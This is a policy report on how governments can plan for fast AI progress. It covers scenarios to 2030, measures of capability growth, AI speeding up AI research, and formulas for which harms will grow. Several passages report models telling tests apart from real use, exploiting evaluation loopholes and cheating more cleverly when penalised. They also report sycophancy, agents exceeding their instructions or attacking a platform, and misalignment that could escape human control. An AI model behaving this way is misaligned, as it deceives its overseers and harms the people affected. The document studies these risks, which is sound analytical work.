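# Preparing policy for rapid AI progress when today's problems and benefits grow and spread

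## Planning for AI effects that grow and spread

Governments use laws, spending programmes and public bodies to try to limit the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and spread its benefits. Much of this policy is slow to take effect. Officials draft a measure, consult on it, take it through parliament and give firms time to comply, so two years can easily pass between the first draft and the date the measure becomes binding. Officials must therefore make assumptions about what AI will be able to do by then, and how it will be affecting people, before anyone has seen the systems that will be in use.

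In a hypothetical case, a justice ministry drafts a rule in December 2026 on the use of AI in court filings, to take effect in January 2028. Its officials can test the current frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), but lawyers in 2028 will probably be using others. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, counts 12 major models released by the American developers Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November 2026, and 44 so far that year. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model that November. Even if the ministry tests that model thoroughly, Anthropic could withdraw it before the rule takes effect.

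The officials might assume, for planning, that AI capability keeps growing fast and that its effects in 2028 are mainly the effects of 2026, larger and in more fields. This assumption includes two claims about effects. The first is that they intensify, so the same harm or benefit gets bigger. The second is that they generalise, so what first appeared in programming or computer security also appears in law, medicine or public administration. It helps to consider the claims separately, because either could be true without the other and the evidence for them differs in quality.

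### Effects that intensify

The ministry's own subject is a good test of the first claim. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide since then that involve AI-fabricated material. Most concern people representing themselves, but more than 800 concern licensed lawyers. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the public database from which these figures come; a copy from April 2026 listed 1,352 cases. For the United States alone, Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives 574 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

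Charlotin's counts are a better guide to the direction of the trend than to the size of the problem. They cover decisions in which a court dealt with invented content, not every false citation in every filing, and they include a few cases where the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. Judges and opposing lawyers have presumably also learned to look for invented content.

Still, the direction is worth explaining, since the models of 2026 are far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023 and the harm grew anyway. A simple identity helps:

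total harm = number of uses × share of uses that go wrong × damage per failure

A harm can grow even as the technology behind it improves, if use rises faster than the failure rate falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawyers and litigants use AI for 10,000 filings a year and that 2 in 100 contain a false citation. Courts then face 200 bad filings. If better models halve the failure rate but AI-assisted filings rise to 60,000, courts face 600. Use seems to be rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Benefits can be calculated the same way, using the value of successful uses instead of the damage from failed ones.

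### Effects that generalise

The second claim rests largely on the spread of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human input, using tools such as a browser or a computer. For example, an agent can open a lawyer's contract files and organise them, whereas a chatbot only gives the lawyer instructions for doing so.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses usage records from Codex, an agent that OpenAI first released in April 2025 for software development. Programming was a natural place to start because its outputs are valuable and comparatively easy to check. Weekly active users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth among people who are not software developers. At OpenAI itself, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times more AI output a month in June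 2026 than in November 2025, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* relays a similar account from Anthropic, where lawyers use AI to process more contracts, accounts payable staff process more invoices, and salespeople close more deals.

Both accounts come from companies that sell the product and whose staff know it unusually well. More tokens also need not mean more useful legal work. Johnston and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI, only 17.3% of active users on organisational accounts had used Codex in the preceding 28 days, and fewer than 1% of those on individual accounts. Five months later, engineering and IT staff were still using frontier models more than colleagues in administration and sales, according to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026). It also reports that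 requests to these models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and late November. At the end of November, Miley (2026) still described a "coming wave" of agents in *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses*.

Use is spreading beyond programming, from a small base. It is reasonable to expect harms to spread with it, because a tool has the same weaknesses when it is used for new kinds of work. An agent that overwrites the wrong file in a software project could overwrite the wrong record in a benefits system. But this is an inference from how the tools work, and the usage figures do not establish it.

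### The two alternatives

AI progress might stall. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written at the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recall that AI has been through "winters" before and say another could follow from a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically.

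A stall in capability would not stop the effects from growing, though. Firms would keep finding uses for the models they already had, and the number of uses in the identity above could rise for years. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) makes a similar point, that significant harm could follow even without dramatic improvements in capability. The planning assumption is therefore more reliable about the growth of effects than about the speed of progress.

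The other possibility is that progress brings new kinds of harm. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, a 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, distinguishes "really good LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT) from future systems that can act purposefully over long periods and learn lastingly from experience. He thinks existing laws and institutions can handle the problems of really good LLMs with some hard adaptation, but that the future systems would need an entirely different policy. He guesses that developers will first build them between 2029 and 2035, though an earlier date would not surprise him much and a later one would not surprise him at all. If he is right, the ministry's rule would work as intended for a year or more before the conditions it was written for began to change.

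Misalignment is one harm that could change in kind. It occurs when an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Mild forms already exist. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. The same tendency could put a system with more autonomy and access beyond human control.

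The Government Office for Science declined to choose between these possibilities. In June 2026 it found that the harms AI already does "could worsen significantly, and new harms could also emerge". It also declined to attach probabilities to its scenarios because of what planners call deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. An insurer knows roughly how many houses in ten thousand will burn, even without knowing which ones. Nobody has comparable figures for AI in 2028, and more data will not necessarily produce them. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same evidence, often reach very different conclusions.

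### Capability, deployment and social effect

When a company announces that its AI can do a task, planners need to know how far that capability has spread. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. The capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment follows when firms build it into widely used products and workflows. Social effects begin when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

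Anthropic's releases of November 2026 illustrate the gap between the first two. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, TecAdmin reports, and Anthropic restricts it to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some enterprise customers, so the capability exists but most people cannot buy it. Anthropic can enforce this restriction because customers use the model over the internet and never receive a copy. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The developer cannot take back copies after release, so almost no gap remains between a capability existing and being available.

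The gap between deployment and social effect can be much longer. Sector-wide productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Sarma and colleagues cite that history but warn against relying on it, since software spreads through existing networks and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Current evidence still points to some friction. At Anthropic, according to Business Today, agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to instruct or approve them. Across 19 kinds of business department, OpenAI found only a moderate correlation, 0.34, between how much a new model improved on a department's typical tasks and how much faster that department's use of frontier models grew. Better models explain part of the growth in use, but much of it depends on other factors.

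Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its models, suggests that the most valuable uses often required firms to reorganise roles and workplaces. The companies described few layoffs but said they had reduced hiring. A labour ministry that tracked only redundancies would miss such a drop. Because the companies are all Anthropic customers, the interviews provide little evidence about firms that tried AI and gave up.

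Different policies respond to different stages of AI progress, and a policy tied to the wrong stage comes too early or too late. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should follow capability, because a dangerous ability can matter before many people have it, while labour and education policy can follow observed economic change. The justice ministry's rule should follow deployment. False citations reach the courts through everyday use of AI by lawyers and litigants, so an impressive laboratory result is not a reason to rewrite the rule.

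### Why adopt the assumption, and what it risks

An advantage of assuming that today's AI effects will grow and spread is that officials can check the assumption. If the effects grow, the American count of fabricated-citation cases should be higher in 2027 than in 2026, unless countermeasures hold it down. If they spread, the share of agent use outside programming should keep rising. Planners who assume a wholly new kind of harm have no comparable data to track, at least until the harm occurs.

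Much of the preparation would be useful even if AI progresses more slowly than assumed. Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, runs a free service that checks citations against more than 18 million in its records. Courts would need such a check in their filing process even if AI stalled tomorrow, and would need it more if use kept growing. Sarma and colleagues draw the same general lesson from defence planning, where preparing for demanding futures often produces tools that also work well in easier ones.

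Preparing for growth also covers a stall, which is the easier case, but it does not necessarily cover new kinds of harm, which may be harder. Assuming that today's problems will grow and spread can make planners complacent about such harms. In the court example, Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client had no need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that had since been set aside. Every case cited in such a brief may be real, so a ministry that had planned for more false citations and bought a tool to detect them would miss these errors.

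Growth in AI's effects can also hide a change in kind. Ball expects that even the arrival of the future systems he describes would at first resemble the years before it, only "faster, more intense, and always more explicit", and that institutions would then begin to fail. An official who had assumed that effects would intensify steadily would think the assumption was holding. The Government Office for Science expects more capable systems to be harder to evaluate, so testing may not correct that impression.

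Legislating now against every imaginable problem is a poor remedy. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Ball opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier AI safety, partly because it would have written thresholds of training computation into statute, which he thought were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. He had also said publicly which advance in the models' reasoning would change his mind, and he came to support the successor bill, SB 53, after OpenAI released a model that he thought had made that advance. A reader replied beneath the essay that waiting can also limit a government's choices, because AI politics may become too coarse and too entangled with corporate interests for a prudent law to pass. That seems right,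 so a decision to wait needs as much justification as a decision to act.

A ministry that adopts the assumption would naturally start by choosing the pace of AI progress and the range of futures to plan for. It would then decide which present harms and benefits are likely to grow, and test its possible measures against each of those futures. Next, it would decide in advance which observations would require it to act or reconsider. Finally, it would prepare for a crisis that occurs before it makes any of those observations.

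## How fast to plan for, and across which futures

A government can plan for several speeds of AI progress without deciding which is most likely. A speed is worth including if the evidence does not rule it out and it would change what the government does. For example, the justice ministry would need different court rules if models in 2028 can conduct most of a case than if they can only draft a brief. Where two speeds would lead to the same rule, the ministry can treat them as one.

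Official scenarios are a convenient place to start. A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future, which planners use to test their plans, not as a prediction. In 2026, the UK government and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, each published a set of scenarios that look ahead to 2030.

### Official scenarios for 2030

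The Government Office for Science built its five scenarios from six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each has a scale from 1 to 5, with plausible but extreme outcomes at the ends. The method dates from 2023, when the office used five uncertainties and combined the two extremes of each into 32 possible scenarios. The team discarded those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update separated labour displacement from adoption because how widely people use AI is a separate question from how it affects jobs. The scenarios leave out UK government responses so that officials can test possible responses against them.

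The OECD's set of scenarios is simpler and mainly varies capability. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They concluded that the evidence up to October 2025 was insufficient to rule out any of them. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress. Like the British office, they assigned no probabilities to the scenarios.

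Neither body compared its scenarios with the planning assumption that capability grows fast and today's effects grow and spread. The last column below shows that comparison.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Fit with the planning assumption |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Slow Burn | Progress has slowed, few organisations adopt AI widely, and security measures contain most harms | Poor: capability and effects both grow less than assumed |
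| UK: Open Frontier | Progress has slowed, but adoption is significant and security measures struggle with many harms | Effects fit, capability does not |
| UK: Augmented Growth | Progress has continued, people oversee most tasks, and the economy booms | Good, with benefits ahead of harms |
| UK: Transformation Economy | Progress has continued, AI does most tasks without people, and profits mostly go overseas | Good, with severe effects on jobs |
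| UK: Take-Off | Progress has accelerated, and misaligned systems pose severe risks | Poor: harms of a new kind appear |
| OECD: Progress Stalls | Models are about as capable as in 2025, but their use keeps spreading | Effects may fit, capability does not |
| OECD: Progress Slows | AI does well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days | Partial |
| OECD: Progress Continues | AI does many digital professional tasks that might take a person a month | Good |
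| OECD: Progress Accelerates | AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Poor: effects may change in kind |

Open Frontier is perhaps the most instructive of the nine scenarios, because harms grow there even though the technology disappoints. A department with time for only three would probably learn most from Open Frontier, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, since each strains existing institutions for a different reason. If the department is testing an expensive measure, it should add Slow Burn, where the money is most likely to look wasted.

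### The measured pace

Planners need a measure of capability to judge which scenarios current trends point towards. The most widely cited comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an American non-profit. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

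The Government Office for Science, citing METR's figures, reports that the time horizon of frontier models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, or about seven and a half doublings. That implies a doubling every three months. But METR's value for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was also close to 4 minutes, and counting from then gives a doubling time of nearly five months.

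From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, the figure Hobbs and colleagues use. Later estimates are closer to four months. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires models to succeed 80% of the time, and in June Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months. Four months is a reasonable doubling time to assume for a fast pace, and seven months for a moderate one.

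Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would pass a working month (about 160 hours) around May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and around April 2028 if it doubles every seven. Simple extrapolation therefore reaches something like the OECD's Progress Continues scenario well before 2030. The match is loose because the scenario covers professional work in general, while METR's figure describes software tasks that a model fails half the time.

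The longest horizon estimates are also the least reliable. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of METR's longest tasks, METR can tell only that the model's horizon is longer than those tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By then it had already estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. So this measure cannot show whether progress has sped up or slowed since then.

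Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an alternative measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, so it remains useful after models master any single test. Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The points are useful for comparing periods, but they have no everyday meaning and cannot be converted directly into doublings of task length. In *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has proposed another measure, which would track how well models predict text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI has asked other developers to publish the same figures.

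### AI that speeds up AI research

Both trends could steepen if AI does more of the development of AI. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design their own successors with no human help. The doubling time would then keep getting shorter, so planners could not rely on a constant one.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for an early stage of this process. To meet it, the company must observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year, and automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the gain. The company bases its normal pace of progress on periods without significant AI help. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough by itself, since progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

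In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. On 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged that the new model's effect on its research was "in line with current trends". On 9 November it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

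Zinner notes that the two November statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also thinks the judgement about the model was wrong. Either way, the filing is a forecast by a company with private evidence, and Anthropic did not disclose which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

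The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal test scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores for Anthropic's models, released and unreleased, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

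The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Governments plan for the whole frontier, so 1.4 may be more relevant, although it presumably leaves out anything those other companies have not released. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

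Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that explaining the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much.

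Some of the more striking numbers deserve little weight. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even an accurate answer would not translate directly into faster research. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, examines what happens when work other than coding is the bottleneck. Suppose a researcher spends half her time on code and half on work that AI cannot speed up. If coding became instant, she could still at most double her output.

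OpenAI published its own evidence in *Research acceleration* on 18 November 2026. Its agents completed 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For assignments of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were good at monitoring training runs (79%) and poor at writing the software that serves models to users (25%). A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds OpenAI's caveat that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% above Epoch's rate of 14 and far short of a doubling.

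The November evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI research at both companies, but it does not establish that the pace at the frontier has doubled, let alone that it will keep doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports similar warnings from other experts. Cotra's calculation assumes that each improvement in AI produces a further speed-up of comparable size. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Planners should therefore seriously test their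 policies against an accelerating pace, without making it their central case.

Developers could also slow down on purpose. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either date.

### The case for a slower pace

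AI progress could slow if adding computing power stops producing useful gains. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Models improved predictably as they grew, a pattern known as scaling laws, but these laws describe past data and do not guarantee useful gains from the next increase. Some researchers also think that current models work mainly by sophisticated memorisation, which would limit what more scale can achieve, though others dispute this.

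Real work also seems to be harder for AI than benchmark tasks. METR's time horizon for the best models was about 12 hours in February 2026. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of real assignments of two to four hours, even for researchers who probably know the tools as well as anyone. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI counts only work done without human intervention and its assignments are less tidy than test tasks. But untidy assignments are more like the work of a law firm or a benefits office.

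Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat advances in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption as separate processes. Adoption is the slow part, because people have to learn new habits, firms have to reorganise, and institutions have to rewrite rules and settle who is liable for mistakes. It is slowest where errors are dangerous and users rightly demand proof of safety. On this view, AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the models improve every month. The low use of agents outside OpenAI that Johnston and colleagues found in mid-2026 fits this account.

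These arguments are good reasons to keep a slow scenario in the range, but they do not justify planning for it alone. The diffusion argument concerns effects that need many adopters, such as higher productivity across an industry, whereas a cyberattack needs only one capable user. AI developers also adopt their own tools quickly, and those tools help to build the next models. Spending on AI has grown fast as well. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This revenue is some evidence of use, though not of lasting benefit.

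### Growth during a delay

The lead time of a measure is the time between deciding on it and its taking effect. If capability doubles at a steady rate, a simple formula gives its growth in the meantime:

growth during a delay = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, a law on frontier AI, in July 2026, and the audits it requires start in 2028, about 18 months later. With a four-month doubling time, 18 months allow 4.5 doublings, which is growth by a factor of about 23 (2^4.5). With a seven-month doubling time the factor is about 6, and in a stall it is 1. The table gives the factors for other delays, including the 13 months between the drafting of the justice ministry's hypothetical rule and its taking effect.

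| Delay | Stall | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 13 months (court rule) | 1 | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| 18 months (Illinois audits) | 1 | 5.9 | 23 |
| 24 months | 1 | 11 | 64 |

The gap between the columns widens with the delay. After six months, the fast pace has produced about one and a half times as much growth as the moderate one, and after two years about six times as much. A government that shortens its lead time therefore faces less growth and depends less on having guessed the pace correctly. This is useful under deep uncertainty because officials can often do more to shorten their own timetable than to improve AI forecasts.

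The formula assumes a constant doubling time. As a stress test, suppose it fell from four months to two halfway through the Illinois delay. The factor would then be about 108 instead of 23. Multiplying 23 by METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration would count some of the speed-up twice, because METR dates the speed-up from October 2025 and the four-month readings are from May and June 2026.

All these factors refer to the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. A factor of 23 would raise the horizon from 12 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. It does not mean that AI would become 23 times as intelligent, firms 23 times as productive or harm 23 times as great. Total harm depends instead on the number of uses, the share that go wrong and the damage per failure.

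Longer horizons can still change each of those quantities, sometimes abruptly. Suppose a certain kind of fraud takes a skilled person 40 hours (an invented figure). Doubling the horizon from 5 hours to 10 might barely change the number of frauds, while doubling it from 30 to 60 could change it a lot.

Planners can use the factor most directly to check whether a measure would still work on the systems it will apply to. An auditor can read the full record of what an agent did during a 12-hour task, but will need another method if the agent has run thousands of tasks that would each take a person seven weeks. Illinois has until 2028 to find such a method.

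## Deciding which of today's harms will grow

Faster growth in AI capability will make some harms grow faster than others, and could make some shrink. A better model might cite fewer nonexistent court cases but be more useful to fraudsters. Before a ministry pays for countermeasures, it needs to estimate which current harms will be larger by the time those countermeasures take effect.

### A formula for yearly harm

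The identity used earlier for fabricated citations left out the failures that someone catches in time. Adding them gives:

yearly harm = number of uses × chance of harm per use × severity × share not intercepted

Interception means anything that stops a failure before it does damage, such as a clerk who looks up a citation or a bank that blocks a payment. Severity is the average damage done by a failure that gets through.

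Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents in one country carry out 100 million tasks a year and 3 in every 10,000 fail harmfully, making 30,000 harmful failures. People and software intercept half of these, so 15,000 get through. A few years later, only 1 task in 10,000 fails harmfully, but the agents carry out a billion tasks a year, so there are 100,000 harmful failures. To keep harm from increasing, people and software must now intercept 85,000 of them, or 85%.

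The same calculation works for any harm, as long as severity stays constant:

new share let through = old share let through × improvement in reliability ÷ growth in use

In the example this is 50% × 3 ÷ 10, or 15%. If the average failure also did twice as much damage, the share let through would have to halve to 7.5%.

The workload grows even faster than one would expect from the percentages. Interceptions rise from 15,000 to 85,000 a year, so a regulator that relies on human inspectors would need nearly six times as many, even though each task is three times as safe.

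The four factors also affect one another. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that firms adapt to rules, so compliance can improve while harm moves to places that regulators watch less closely. For example, a duty to log every agent task might push some users towards tools that keep no logs. The measured interception rate would then rise, while the real one could fall. The formula is therefore more useful for finding which factor a plan depends on than for forecasting a total.

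### What moves each factor

When AI gets cheaper, people use it more, including for many tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do. Wider access also increases use, and it brings in people with less training, such as litigants without a lawyer.

As AI systems become more skilled, they are less likely to fail at a given task, but the number of failures can still rise because people use the systems for more work. In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano, who leads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, cited a benchmark of freelance assignments that take a person about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said AI systems completed around 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. Few clients would have given real work to a system that almost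 always failed, but many might try one that succeeds two times in five, so this improvement can produce the first large wave of failures.

Users also give better models longer tasks. If they always choose tasks as long as the model's time horizon, the model will fail about half of them, however long the horizon becomes.

Giving agents more autonomy leaves people fewer chances to notice mistakes. Anthropic's agents spend 80% of each session waiting for people, so without those waits they could do up to five times as much work in the same time. Firms therefore have a strong commercial reason to drop approvals, which would increase both the number of uses and the share of failures that get through.

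When many organisations rely on the same AI model, they can all fail at once. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a serious AI dosing fault (these numbers are also invented). If the hospitals use unrelated systems, on average one has the fault each year, and nearby hospitals can take its patients. If they all use the same model and the fault lies in the model, no hospital has the fault in most years, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them have it at once. The average number of faults is the same in both cases, but the damage is probably far greater in the second because no unaffected hospital remains to help. Annual averages don't show this risk, so planners need to ask separately how many organisations could fail on the same day.

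Better defence reduces the share of failures that get through. Some of it can grow as fast as AI use, since software can check a million citations almost as easily as a thousand. Human defence is harder to expand and may even decline. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over. If junior lawyers no longer learn to research case law, fewer senior lawyers will eventually be able to spot a bad argument.

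### Why an effect spreads from one field to another

AI tends to improve fastest in fields where a computer can check the output. For example, a computer can test software and verify mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Developers use these checks during training, when a model can make a huge number of attempts and learn from the successful ones. Users rely on similar checks to discard bad results.

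Programming came first, and mathematics followed in 2026. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's argument that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than the field had made in the previous decade. He thinks machine learning might be next, because it resembles mathematics and attracts far more investment. But he called it "messier" and said a shortage of computing power holds it back more than mathematics.

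MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, predict more generally that AI will speed up fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as computer science and computational biology, more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Official timetables can add to the delay. The American medicines regulator must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after Pfizer announced the trial results.

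Such delays hold back benefits more reliably than harms. A company cannot sell a drug designed by AI until it has finished the trials, but a fraudster can use AI without anyone's approval. Competition can also push AI into fields where its work is hard to check. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that give AI more control to outcompete those that insist on strict human oversight.

The fields to watch most closely are therefore those where people adopt AI quickly and cannot easily check its work. A benefits office that uses AI to write assessments of disabled claimants can check the dates and sums, but it has no comparable way to check whether an assessment is fair.

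### Three groups of harms

Officials can sort a harm in five steps:

1. Choose a unit to count, such as court filings or agent tasks.
2. Judge whether each of the four factors will rise or fall before a new measure could take effect, and write down the evidence.
3. Calculate the share of failures that someone must intercept to keep the harm level.
4. Ask whether the people and tools responsible could realistically reach that share.
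5. Record which observation would change the answer.

A harm is **likely to grow** if AI progress raises several factors at once and defenders have no clear lead. Cyberattacks and scams are good candidates, because better models help less skilled attackers and lower the cost of each attempt. Damage by agents that exceed their instructions is another, because firms are giving agents more tasks, more access and less supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which no chatbot of 2023 could have done. But the case that these harms will grow rests mainly on the mechanisms described here, because one serious incident can't show how often such incidents happen.

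Simple factual errors, such as invented citations and wrong dates, should become less frequent per use as models improve and software looks up facts automatically. The total may still rise, as the count of fabricated-citation cases has. Determining whether the error rate per filing fell would also require the number of AI-assisted filings with no invented material.

The errors that remain may also be harder to catch, like the dropped arguments that a citation checker misses. A lawyer who checked everything when every third draft contained an invented case may stop looking after a year without finding one. For this group, a falling error rate alone does not justify cutting the budget for checks.

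It is unclear whether sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, will grow. It stems partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people rate highly. This training rewards flattery if people prefer it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because the model had become too flattering.

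That episode supports two opposite forecasts. Developers can notice flattery and reduce it, so it may become less common, but they may also catch only the crude kind. Christiano describes a similar problem with cheating, where models that developers penalise sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Flattery is also unusually hard to catch because the person best placed to notice it enjoys it. A more capable model could be better at honest criticism or at subtle praise, so whether flattery grows depends largely on what developers choose to reward.

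Emotional dependence on chatbots is harder still to forecast, and counting conversations is a poor way to measure it. The harm, if it occurs, builds up over months in one person, and the same conversations may comfort somebody else. Kulveit and colleagues include companionship among the roles in which AI could become more competitive than people. A better companion could relieve loneliness or replace friends, and usage figures would look the same in both cases. A health ministry could learn more by following a sample of users and non-users for several years and asking about their sleep, friendships and mood. Such a survey is cheap compared with most regulation, and officials should start it early because they cannot collect the baseline afterwards.

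### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent attempt to rank AI risks, offers a partial check on this sorting. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates and reasons, see what the others wrote, and may then revise their answers. The survey ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

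The experts considered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies continue as before, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

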